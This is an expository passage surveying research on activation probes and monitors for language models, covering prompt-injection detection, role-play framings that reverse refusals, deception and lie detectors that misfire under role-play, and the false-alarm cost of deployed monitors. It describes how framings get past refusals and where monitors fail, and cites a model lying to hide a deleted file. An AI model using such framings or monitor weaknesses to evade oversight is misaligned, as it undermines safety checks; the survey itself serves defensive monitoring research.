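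A text-only baseline separated attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the improved probes, but the probe's threshold transferred better to new applications. With thresholds set on the training applications, the probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in the new applications, while the baseline caught 38%.

None of Kale and Vishwanath's harmless cases quotes a genuine attack. Each contains either no injected text, a harmless notice or a harmless instruction. But a security blog might print an injection as an example of what to look for, and an agent that summarises the blog should not raise an alarm, because the blog is only quoting the attack.

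### Detecting a command and detecting its effect

A probe can also detect a command without indicating whether the model will obey it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of reading a model's internal state on 2,000 injection attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts with the same template. They counted an attack as successful only if the model did what the attacker wanted. Quoting, translating or warning about the command didn't count, so their labels distinguish repeating words from acting on them. The table gives AUROCs for three of the methods.

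| What the method reads | Qwen, attack obeyed | Qwen, attack not obeyed | Gemma, attack obeyed | Gemma, attack not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injection, at the last token | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Resemblance of the text to a system message | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The probe for the presence of an injection did best on attacks that the model didn't obey, while attention and resemblance to a system message did best on attacks that worked. Of the other two methods, one did best on attacks that failed and the other on attacks that worked, and this was the same in both models. A high score for "there is a command here" may therefore be a poor indicator of whether the model is treating the command as its own instruction.

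Different wording could explain some of this, because the successful and unsuccessful attacks were different texts. Gupta and Tembey had also strengthened some attacks, including 234 for Gemma, until they worked. If those attacks sounded less like typical injections, a presence probe would score them lower even if the model's response had no effect on the score. A cleaner test would use the same attack and compare runs where the model obeyed it with runs where it didn't.

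The resemblance measure builds on work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who trained probes to detect whether a model represents text as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. Gupta and Tembey report that attacks whose text these probes rated least like a user's message succeeded 2% of the time, while those rated most like one succeeded 70% of the time. The activations seem to carry something like a speaker label. Its link to the model's behaviour is a correlation, but it bears more directly on the distinction between using and mentioning words than anything in the harm-probe literature.

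It still doesn't cover the moderator's case. Role probes learn from differences between the parts of a conversation, and a tool's output normally arrives in its own part. The moderator pastes the forger's message into the user's turn, so a probe could correctly identify every word as the user's text and still fail to detect that the user is quoting someone.

No published study appears to have compared harm probes' results when a user asserts a harmful statement with their results when the user quotes the same statement or attributes it to someone else. Models' answers often reflect this distinction, but nobody has shown that a harm probe detects it.

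## Fiction and role-play

On Searle's account, a user who asks for a crime story makes a real request, while the story's narrator only pretends to assert things. Someone who wants a forged passport can make a real request look like fiction by giving the model a role to play and presenting the request as part of that role. Models often answer requests framed this way that they would otherwise refuse.

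A fictional framing could change a model's response to a harmful request in two ways. It might change how the model reads the request, so that the model takes a demand for instructions to be a piece of fiction. Or the model might read the request as before and only respond differently. A monitor that relies on the model's judgement would also fail in the first case, but it could still flag the request in the second.

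### Reading the request and responding to it

Chua and colleagues found that a persona prompt weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, which suggests that only the response changes. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined this with matched pairs. For each harmful request they took from AdvBench and HarmBench, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output but no harmful goal. They gave four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each request plain and in four framings. The models refused 41 to 99% of the plain harmful requests and, on average across the framings, 0 to 10% of the framed ones.

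For each version, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of the request, and separately over the formatting tokens that introduce the reply. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a contrast, as in a difference-of-means probe. If $r$ is the contrast for plain requests and $\delta$ the contrast for framed ones, the projection score is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

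A score of 1 means the framed contrast is as strong along the plain direction as the plain contrast is, and 0 means none of it lies along that direction. For example, if the plain contrast is (4, 3), a framed contrast of (3, 3) scores 21/25, or 0.84, and one of (1, 0) scores 4/25, or 0.16.

The researchers kept only the harmful requests that a model refused when they were stated plainly, and split them by whether the model still refused once the framing was added. The table gives the ranges across three models, using the last quarter of each model's layers. The fourth model, Qwen3 14B, refused none of its requests once the framing was added, so it had no refused group to compare.

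| Where the score comes from | AdvBench, refusal reversed | AdvBench, refusal held | HarmBench, refusal reversed | HarmBench, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.76–0.85 |
| The start of the reply | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

At the request, most of the contrast remains under the framing, and it is about equally strong whether or not the model then refuses. At the start of the reply, much less remains, and the score is lower when the model no longer refuses. This difference held when Chowdhury and colleagues measured both groups against the same plain contrast and excluded framings under which few refusals remained. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the reply when it switched from refusing to giving harmful help.

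These results suggest that framing changes how the models respond to a request rather than how they represent it. But part of the stability of the activations at the request follows from how the models work. Framing text after the request cannot affect those activations, and the words that distinguish a harmful request from its counterpart start with the same vectors in every framing.

The plain prompts also came with a standard system message and the framed ones didn't, so the comparison mixes the effect of the framing with the effect of removing that message. Gemma 2 doesn't accept system messages and had none in either condition. Its AdvBench scores were 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply, so the missing message can't be the whole explanation.

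### What the projection score leaves out

A monitor's threshold can fail under a framing even when the projection score at the request is high. The projection score compares framed harmful requests with framed harmless ones, so anything the framing adds to both cancels out. Suppose a monitor gives plain harmful requests an average score of 7 and plain harmless ones 2, and its threshold is 4.5. If a framing adds 3 to every score, the averages become 10 and 5. The contrast is still 5, so the projection score is still 1, but the monitor now flags the average harmless request. This may have happened to Mishra and colleagues' probes, which flagged most harmless prompts with jailbreak-style framing.

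A low score at the start of the reply is also ambiguous. In Gemma, the AdvBench contrast at that position shrank to a quarter of its length on plain prompts and changed direction, with a cosine of about 0.35 to the plain direction. A probe fitted to plain prompts would do badly on these activations, but one fitted to framed prompts might not, because two groups with close averages are still easy to separate if the activations within each group vary very little. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore warn that their score doesn't measure how much information about harm remains recoverable.

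The contrast could also shrink because the harmless requests move towards the harmful ones. Llama shows some sign of this. For one framed version, an automatic judge rated only 14% of the replies to harmless requests as useful and 31% as harmful. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had drifted into harmful material, written something ambiguous or been misjudged. If it had drifted, the framing did change how the model interpreted some of the harmless requests.

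Each harmless counterpart in the experiment drops the harmful goal altogether, so none of them asks for a dark scene without a usable method in it. A strong contrast at the request suggests that a framing doesn't hide a forger's intent. The false-alarm rate on fiction depends on whether the same signal stays low when a novelist asks for a scene in which a smuggler buys a passport, and the experiment doesn't test this.

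### Restoring refusal

To test whether the activations at the start of the reply affect refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the framed contrast from the plain one and added the difference back to the activations for framed harmful requests. They did this only for requests where the framing had reversed the refusal, so the refusal rate started at zero. With the best settings, it rose to between 71 and 100% in Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5. In Qwen3 the gain ranged from 0.2 to 100 percentage points, depending heavily on the framing. The researchers chose the settings and measured the effect on the same requests, so the best figures are probably too high. Still, the prompts didn't change, so the edited activations must have influenced the refusals.

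They then tried a related edit on requests set aside for testing, moving the activations towards their average for prompts without one part of the framing. This restored many refusals of harmful requests, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edit seems mostly to have lowered Gemma's threshold for refusing, with little improvement in its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, the direction of the edit would be a poor guide to which framed requests are harmful.

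### Carrying out an activity and analysing it

One experiment comes closer than any other to separating two requested acts inside a model. Chowdhury and colleagues had found that a small group of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, strongly influenced how Llama 3.1 8B answered framed requests. The experiment tested whether these heads respond to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it.

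The researchers wrote three pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair asks how to carry out an activity and the other asks for an analysis of it, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Across 32 harmful requests, the model refused every carry-out version but often gave harmful help in response to the analyse versions. They then recorded the heads' outputs on the carry-out prompts and inserted them while the model processed the matching analyse prompts.

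| Outputs inserted into an analyse prompt | Change in harmful replies, percentage points | Requests out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, from a carry-out prompt | −44 to −59 | 14 to 19 fewer |
| Random heads, from a carry-out prompt | 0 to −3 | at most 1 fewer |
| Selected heads, from another wording of "analyse" | −12.5 and +25 | 4 fewer and 8 more |

The first two results are what one would expect if the selected heads carried a marker for the requested act. The last result doesn't fit, because two ways of asking for an analysis request the same act, so swapping the heads' outputs between them should have changed nothing. The effects were smaller than those of the carry-out swaps, so the heads may still be somewhat sensitive to the act, but the larger of them was more than half the size of the smallest carry-out effect. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the heads respond to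 the particular instruction and that the test doesn't isolate a stable distinction between carrying out and analysing.

Another explanation is that the inserted outputs may have carried the model's plan to refuse, whatever had caused it. The researchers swapped the outputs at the tokens just before the reply, and the model refused all the carry-out prompts. This would also explain the effects of wording, if some ways of asking for an analysis bring the model closer to refusing than others. Repeating the experiment with harmless activities would help test this explanation. If inserting outputs from "explain how to bake bread" into "analyse the baking of bread" turned an analysis into a recipe, refusal couldn't be the reason.

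Even a reliable marker for analysis wouldn't make a safe monitor, because many of the replies to the analyse prompts contained harmful help.

### Pretended assertion

Role-play also leads models to write false statements themselves. Researchers have trained probes to detect lies and deception in a model's replies, and fiction causes much the same problem for these probes as quotation does for harm probes.

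A monitor for harmful instructions should largely disregard fictional framing, because readers can follow the instructions even when they appear in a story. But a monitor for deception has to take the framing into account, or it will flag characters' false statements as deception. For example, a novelist whose villain swears that the Earth is flat deceives nobody.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model playing a deceptive character may have no intention to deceive anyone. They compare it to an actor or a novelist, who knowingly says false things and expects the audience to know it. In their example, from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and surrounded the line with descriptions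 of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest, though it reads like fiction.

Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use. All but one rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have drawn attention to the artificiality, so the answers don't show that the models recognized the prompts as artificial during the role-play. Searle's account depends on the author's intentions, which Smith and colleagues think are very hard to establish for a language model from a transcript.

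People who build these detectors therefore have to decide what they are looking for. Some look for statements that contradict what the model otherwise believes, and others for an intention to mislead:

| What the model does | Contradicts its usual beliefs? | Intends to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a mistake by telling a user that a deleted file is safe | yes | yes |
| Says the Earth is flat, playing a flat-earther at the user's request | yes | no |
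| Misleads a customer using only true statements | no | yes |

A detector that flags the flat-earther is correct under the first standard but raises a false alarm under the second. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) uses something like the first standard. It targets asserted statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. This leaves open whether a line in a play counts as asserted.

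### Lie detectors under role-play

The largest test of lie detectors on role-play also uses the first standard. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. Their reason is practical, since a user who reads a falsehood may suffer the same harm whatever led the model to write it.

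The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered factual questions once as an assistant and once as one of 15 characters who would get them wrong, such as a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In the first test, they ran a probe on each answer under the prompt that had produced it. The probe could score well on this test by detecting the prompt instead of whether the answer was true, because every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt. For the second test, the researchers placed both answers under the same character prompt. The table gives average AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

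| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| New probe: true and false statements, some of them false on instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 |
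| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |

The last two probes did well when the prompt revealed the answer. When it didn't, they performed below chance, meaning they tended to rate the character's falsehood as the more honest answer.

Instruction-following is one likely cause, since the false answer is the one that follows instructions under a flat-earther prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this separately with questions such as 7 + 6, asking for the answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, meaning they mostly rated the false answer that followed instructions above the true one that didn't. The exception did well on this test but gave reversed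 results on others.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on questions where the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. In those examples, giving the true answer always means disobeying, so the probe can't use obedience as a shortcut. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test and at least 0.900 on the character answers in all three models. The researchers say the perfect score is expected, since they designed the training data to remove that shortcut. The result on the characters is better evidence because the probe was not trained on those characters.

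The model's activations still encode whether a claim is true while it plays a character who denies it, much as a harmful request keeps most of its contrast inside a framing. But the new probe succeeds by ignoring the pretence, so it should score an actor's false line and a real lie alike. That suits an operator who wants to catch misinformation but would be a nuisance on a platform for novelists. There may also be other shortcuts. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' shortcut tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers shared the character prompt.

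The new probe performed worst on characters from invented worlds, probably because it isn't obvious what "true" means there. A wizard who says magic exists is wrong about our world but right about his own. Smith and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask whether fictional text should count as false at all.

### Probes that flag innocent fiction

A probe meant to detect an intention to mislead should not flag innocent fiction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a standard deception probe on Gemma 2 9B flagged many harmless examples of fiction writing. They base this on reading individual cases and give no rate.

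The result is less surprising given how the probe was trained. Its training prompts instruct the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then supply the same true statement as the reply in both cases. The probe reads the activations before the statement is complete. Natarajan and colleagues infer that it detects the intention to deceive. But in every "deceptive" example, the model is playing a deceiver while stating a fact, so the probe could equally have learned to recognise that kind of role.

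Natarajan and colleagues also found a case where the deception probe flagged a truthful answer. The prompt cast the model as a spokesperson for an aircraft manufacturer and pressed it to protect the company's reputation, but the model gave an honest answer that was awkward for the company. A second probe, trained on prompts about overt lies, correctly did not flag it. The researchers suggest that the first probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This fits the bracket test, where a probe trained on similar instructions scored 0.170.

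In one study, probes were trained on 23 kinds of prompt, seven of which were controls for harmless behaviour, including joking and role-play. The control probes' scores clustered together, apart from those of the deception probes. This is modest evidence that activations might distinguish role-play from deception, though the two sets of prompts also differ in wording.

Deception probes, unlike harm probes, have been tested directly on cases where the model repeats someone else's words. In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) wrote examples that contain falsehoods but no deceit. In some, the model is sarcastic or plays a game of giving only wrong answers. In others, it speaks as a medieval peasant, rehearses a liar's line as an actor, or translates the line for somebody else. The translator, like a moderator, repeats words without asserting them.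 Two published deception probes often had high false-alarm rates on these examples.

Gupta and colleagues included only honest examples in this test. The results show that the probes raise false alarms when the model recites or translates a lie, but not whether the same sentence would have scored higher if the model itself had been lying. A probe could distinguish the two cases quite well and still flag both because its threshold is too low, as happened with many of Schwarz's matched pairs.

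### Open pretence and assumed roles

A third possibility is that the role changes what the model takes to be true, in which case an in-character falsehood is neither a lie nor a pretence. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, a different company's model, when a system prompt had told it that it was Qwen. The effect was much weaker when the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They think the first prompt may have changed Gemini's beliefs about itself.

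Some evidence from activation measurements suggests that models represent open pretence differently from an assumed role. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) compares conversations in which the model plays a role with conversations in which a user openly asks for a story. The model's internal representations of what is factual shifted much less after the stories than after the role-play. They barely changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a conscious language model with the same name as the model under test. This evidence is tentative because there were only two stories, and they differed from the role-playing conversations in other ways besides being openly fictional.

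Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied 15 historical characters and false statements that people of their time believed. They trained a probe on plain true and false statements and scaled its readings so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Prompting a model to play Darwin, for instance, changed what it said but had little effect on the probe's readings. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers raised the readings for the period's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged on such a claim, the trained model stood by it 14% of the time, and it often retracted the claim while staying in character.

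A more thorough method of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. Models with emergent misalignment, which results from narrow training on bad behaviour, shifted even more on statements that denied or excused historical atrocities. So the effects of training seem to range from playing a role, which the model drops when challenged, to a changed view of the facts.

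This study applied its probe to statements in the user's turn. Von Klinski and colleagues object that this leaves it unclear whether the model would have made the statements itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the assistant's turn, but the model had not written the statements in either case.

None of these studies tests the same false sentence both as a lie and as a line in an acknowledged story. That comparison would show whether activations distinguish pretending to assert something from actually asserting it. The story version is easy to produce, but the lie is harder because the model must say the sentence in order to mislead someone. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label that way.

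## What the confusion costs a monitor in service

Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, so a monitor that confuses them with legitimate requests on the same topics can raise many more false alarms than true ones, even if it looks accurate in testing.

### A million prompts

Suppose an assistant receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, 20,000 are legitimate requests on the same topics, and 979,000 are about ordinary things. This mix is an assumption, because Schwarz's matched pairs don't show how often such requests occur in practice. The error rates are measured results from the Qwen 2.5 32B probe, which flagged fewer legitimate requests than Schwarz's other four difference-of-means probes. It detected 94.3% of the harmful requests in the main pairs, but it also flagged 68.6% of their harmless partners. It flagged none of XSTest's 250 harmless questions.

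At those rates, the monitor flags 943 harmful prompts and 13,720 legitimate ones, so only about 6% of its flags are right. The general formula is

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{N_h D}{N_h D + N_s F_s + N_o F_o}$$

where $N_h$, $N_s$ and $N_o$ are the numbers of harmful, same-topic and ordinary prompts, $D$ is the detection rate, and $F_s$ and $F_o$ are the false-alarm rates on the two harmless groups. The example sets $F_o$ to zero, which is generous. No false alarms in 250 prompts is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. That rate would add 14,685 false flags and cut the share to about 3%.

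The result also depends heavily on the assumed mix. With 2,000 legitimate same-topic requests instead of 20,000, 41% of the flags would be right. With 20,000, at least half of the flags would be right only if the monitor flagged fewer than 5% of those legitimate requests.

A better monitor gives considerably different results. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam. They tested it on 1,000 harmful requests about hacking techniques and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. They also tested Kimi K3, a large language model that read the same requests as text and scored them. The table applies the measured rates to the million prompts, again assuming no false alarms on ordinary ones. "Looser" and "stricter" refer to thresholds meant to flag at most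 5% and 1% of harmless conversations.

| Monitor | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | Legitimate prompts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, Qwen 2.5 32B | 943 | 57 | 13,720 | 6% |
| Iris, looser threshold | 787 | 213 | 1,146 | 41% |
| Iris, stricter threshold | 676 | 324 | 400 | 63% |
| Kimi K3, looser threshold | 755 | 245 | 586 | 56% |

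Alfano and colleagues' harmless requests were not matched to the harmful ones, so the two kinds were probably easier to tell apart than Schwarz's pairs. The assumption about ordinary prompts also matters more for a better monitor. If Iris at the looser threshold flagged 0.1% of them, the 979 extra false flags would lower the share of flags that are correct from 41% to 27%.

### What a threshold set on ordinary chat hides

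In the first example, the monitor flags more than two-thirds of legitimate requests on dangerous topics. These requests, from people such as security staff, moderators, researchers and crime writers, make up 2% of prompts and account for every false alarm. An operator might miss the problem by looking only at the false-alarm rate over all harmless traffic, which is 1.4%. Testing the monitor on XSTest would reveal no false alarms.

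Some users would fare worse than others. Schwarz's main set has seven harmless requests in each of ten categories. Four of the five monitors flagged all seven in at least one category, and the Qwen 2.5 32B monitor flagged six of seven in its worst category. Seven requests are too few to estimate the rate for a category, but an average over categories can hide a group of users whom the monitor nearly always flags.

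People who work on these topics also send many such requests. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited activation monitors for AI agents and pointed out how quickly the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. If each check has a false-alarm rate $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 5% per check gives a 40.1% chance of at least one false flag over ten checks. At Iris's looser threshold, a security analyst who sent ten harmless requests in a day would have about a 45% chance of at least one flag. Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. Some analysts would then see flags constantly while others saw none.

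Thresholds also tend to flag more harmless cases than intended when the traffic changes. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a threshold set on one collection to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 27 to 31% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Gao set thresholds for agents that use tools, aiming to flag at most 10% of the cases in which the agent behaved safely on at least one attempt. On new tasks, the main probe flagged 18.7% of such cases, and a combination of probe and text features flagged 20.0%.

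A probe with a high AUROC can still fail this way. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attacker's instruction.

Gao also works out how many harmless examples an operator needs before setting a threshold. To be 95% confident that a threshold flags at most a share $\alpha$ of harmless cases, the operator needs at least

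$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases. That is 59 cases for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent that used a web browser, only 23 were available, so the procedure set no threshold at all.

These cases must come from the traffic that the limit is meant to cover. An operator who wants to flag at most 1% of moderators' requests therefore needs about 300 harmless requests from moderators, and can't substitute other users' requests for recipes or holiday plans. Those 300 are enough to set the threshold, but the monitor may still detect few harmful requests at that threshold.

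### Requiring sustained evidence

Many monitors score each token as the text arrives. If training gives most weight to the highest scores, a single alarming word can trigger a flag. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a paper with several Anthropic co-authors, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) describe how an earlier Anthropic probe design flagged a science-fiction novelist for asking whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too much like a real disease. They note that such false alarms persisted even though the earlier probe's training data included a substantial amount of harmless text from the same field.

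Their remedy is to require evidence from more than one place. The probe averages its token scores over windows of 16 tokens. During training, the score for the whole exchange is the mean of the $K$ highest windows, with $K$ usually set to 8:

$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar{z}_t$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the average for the window that ends at token $t$, and $\mathcal{T}_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest windows. Suppose the novelist's question has four separate windows that score 6, 1, 0 and 0, and a request for help with a weapon has four that score 4, 4, 3 and 3. A probe that used only the highest window would rank the novelist's question as more dangerous, by 6 to 4. Averaging all four windows reverses the order, with 1.75 for the question and 3.5 for the request. He and colleagues also penalise uneven scores in harmless exchanges, which discourages isolated spikes.

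The rule is weaker than the example suggests because the real windows overlap. One alarming token raises the average of all 16 windows that contain it, so the eight highest windows may all score high because of the same token.

On conversations about biological weapons, the new method raised detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by 35.55% over strong earlier probes. This probably means percentage points, since the paper calculates a related figure that way. The probe also no longer flagged the novelist's question.

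The new probe's performance depended on the harmless text. He and colleagues used a version of AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 96.0% when the harmless examples were ordinary chats, but 68.3% on a collection of biology conversations, where the harmless examples shared the subject of the harmful ones. The lower score was still about 15 points better than the next-best probe's. The two sets also contained different harmful conversations, so topic may not explain the whole gap.

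Another of their tests comes close to the use–mention distinction. They generated 448 harmless prompts containing terms associated with biological weapons, in settings such as crossword clues, translations and questions about a word's origin. Every probe and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier ranked prompts less well on this test. The new probe's AUROC was only 1.5 points higher than the earlier design's on Llama and 2.7 points higher on Qwen3 8B.

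The method also fails on talk about games. In *Plague Inc.*, the player tries to infect the world with a disease, and players ask chatbots how to do it faster. Most of the probes, including the new one, flagged these conversations, which are about spreading a disease from start to finish. Requiring sustained evidence helps a monitor ignore a passing mention, but it can't separate a long harmless discussion from a long harmful one on the same topic. He et al. report the same weakness in long technical conversations between professionals, who are among the people it is most important not to flag.

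### Labelling each part of a conversation

Another remedy is to change the training labels. Developers often give a whole turn or conversation a single label. If a user asks for malware and the model refuses, a conversation-level label marks the refusal as harmful too, so training doesn't teach the probe to distinguish the refusal from the request.

Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and label each chunk by working through a series of questions about cyber policy. They built their training scenarios on the principle that purely defensive work is harmless, while something like network scanning is harmful only when its purpose is malicious. The labels therefore depend on both the topic and what the user is doing. They trained Iris, a small network of about 350,000 parameters, on more than a million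 labelled chunks. Iris carries a running summary from one token to the next, so each score can reflect what came earlier.

At a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, Iris detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations and flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations. Kimi K3, with a threshold set the same way, detected 72.7% of the harmful chunks. Lowering the limit to 1% reduced Iris's detection rate to 65.0%.

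Alfano and colleagues tested whether the labels mattered by training pairs of probes that differed only in whether they used chunk labels or conversation labels. They compared the probes on a score that covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one pair, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests and the conversation-trained probe scored 0.641. The conversation-trained probe was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. Chunk labels may therefore not help an operator who only wants to close offending accounts, but an operator who wants to let a safe reply through has good reason to use them.

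Alfano and colleagues report that Iris stops flagging when the model safely refuses, but they don't give a false-alarm rate for refusals alone. The nearest figure is for all harmless chunks in conversations that also contain harm, which include refusals and unrelated work. Iris flagged 21.0% of these, about 26 times the 0.8% it flagged in wholly harmless conversations. The false-alarm rate may be lower than 21.0%, because many of the flagged chunks looked harmful when the researchers read them, so some may be correct detections.

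The false-alarm rate again varied with the source. The same threshold flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. In the main test set, it flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from Reflection's simulated attacks, 6.9% of those from deployment and 19.3% of those from one outside supplier, though the last figure is very uncertain. About 45% of the deployment conversations in this test contained harm, so they can't have been a random sample of everyday use.

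Chunk labels look promising for the moderator, because the pasted message and the question about it can be separate chunks. But Alfano and colleagues don't report separate results for quoted requests. For this use, the labels would also have to distinguish a harmful message the user wrote from one the user pasted in to have it judged.

### A second, slower classifier

A monitor can also pass the cases it flags to a more accurate classifier. According to Alfano and colleagues, probes alone tend to be less accurate than classifiers built from language models, so developers often use the two together. They cite Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ and Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini as examples. The probe, which takes little compute, runs on everything and passes only what it flags to the language model.

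In the first example, the Qwen probe flags 14,663 of the million prompts. Suppose Kimi K3 then reads those prompts and makes errors at the rates in the table, independently of the probe's errors. It keeps 712 of the 943 true flags and 402 of the 13,720 false ones, so 64% of the remaining flags are correct. Used alone, Kimi K3 would do about as well, but it would have to read all million prompts.

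This calculation is optimistic because a harmless prompt that a probe wrongly flags is probably harder than average for a text classifier too. The second stage also can't recover the 57 harmful prompts that the first missed, which is why operators usually want a first stage that flags too much.

Reasoning before deciding could help or hurt the second classifier, depending on how many false alarms the operator will accept. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to detect unsafe text and tested it with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But when they limited false alarms to 1%, it detected 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

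Reasoning tends to push a classifier's scores towards 0 or 1, even when it is wrong. In one case, a user asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The classifier initially gave this a 9% probability of being unsafe, but the probability rose to 99% as its reasoning mentioned scams and vulnerable viewers. If enough harmless texts end up at 99%, any threshold high enough to pass them will also pass most of the harmful ones. Combining the scores produced with and without reasoning recovered much of the strengths of each.

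This is consistent with the earlier finding that step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 distinguish counterspeech from hate. That experiment used GPT-4's ordinary verdicts, and Chegini and colleagues also found that reasoning improves ordinary verdicts. A second stage may not need a 1% limit, because the first has already removed most of the harmless traffic. If the second stage wrongly kept 5% of the 13,720 false flags, 686 would remain. The models in this study are also fairly old, and newer ones may express doubt more accurately after reasoning. An operator should still test the second stage at the false-alarm rate it will use.

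### Flagging the topic or judging the act

An operator could use a first monitor that mostly detects dangerous topics and sort the flagged cases later, or use a monitor designed to distinguish requesting, asserting, quoting and discussing from the start and accept more misses. The difference-of-means probe and Iris can represent these two approaches, although their rates come from different tests.

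The topic monitor catches 156 more harmful prompts than Iris at its looser threshold, but it raises 12,574 more false alarms, or about 81 for each additional detection. Flagging the topic is therefore worthwhile only if missing a harmful prompt is more than about 81 times as bad as a false alarm.

Whether it does depends mainly on what happens after a flag. If a flag sends the prompt to another classifier, a false alarm takes a fraction of a second and a little computation, and 81 of them may be well worth accepting to catch one forger. If it sends the prompt to a person who takes five minutes to read it, reviewing the topic monitor's flags takes about 1,220 hours for every million prompts, against about 160 for Iris. Reviewers would also read thousands of private messages from people who had done nothing wrong. If a flag blocks the reply, people like the historian and the moderator lose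 the service, and blocking 81 of them to stop one forger is hard to justify. It might still be justified where a single successful misuse could kill many people, as with biological weapons.

Reviewing later allows time for the checks on role and authorisation that Schwarz suggests, but a review after the reply can't take back instructions the user has already read. For dangerous instructions, the second check therefore has to finish before the reply goes out, which usually rules out a human reviewer. Probes are fast enough to do this. When Beam held back each token until Iris had scored it, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds with 64 users on shared hardware.

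Judging the act first avoids flagging most legitimate users, but it lets through innocent requests with dangerous replies, such as the translation of a forger's manual, so the operator would have to monitor replies as well. Iris scores replies, though it detected a slightly smaller share of harmful chunks in them than in requests. Either approach must also catch more than the model's own refusals do with the same number of false alarms, the standard that *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* applied.

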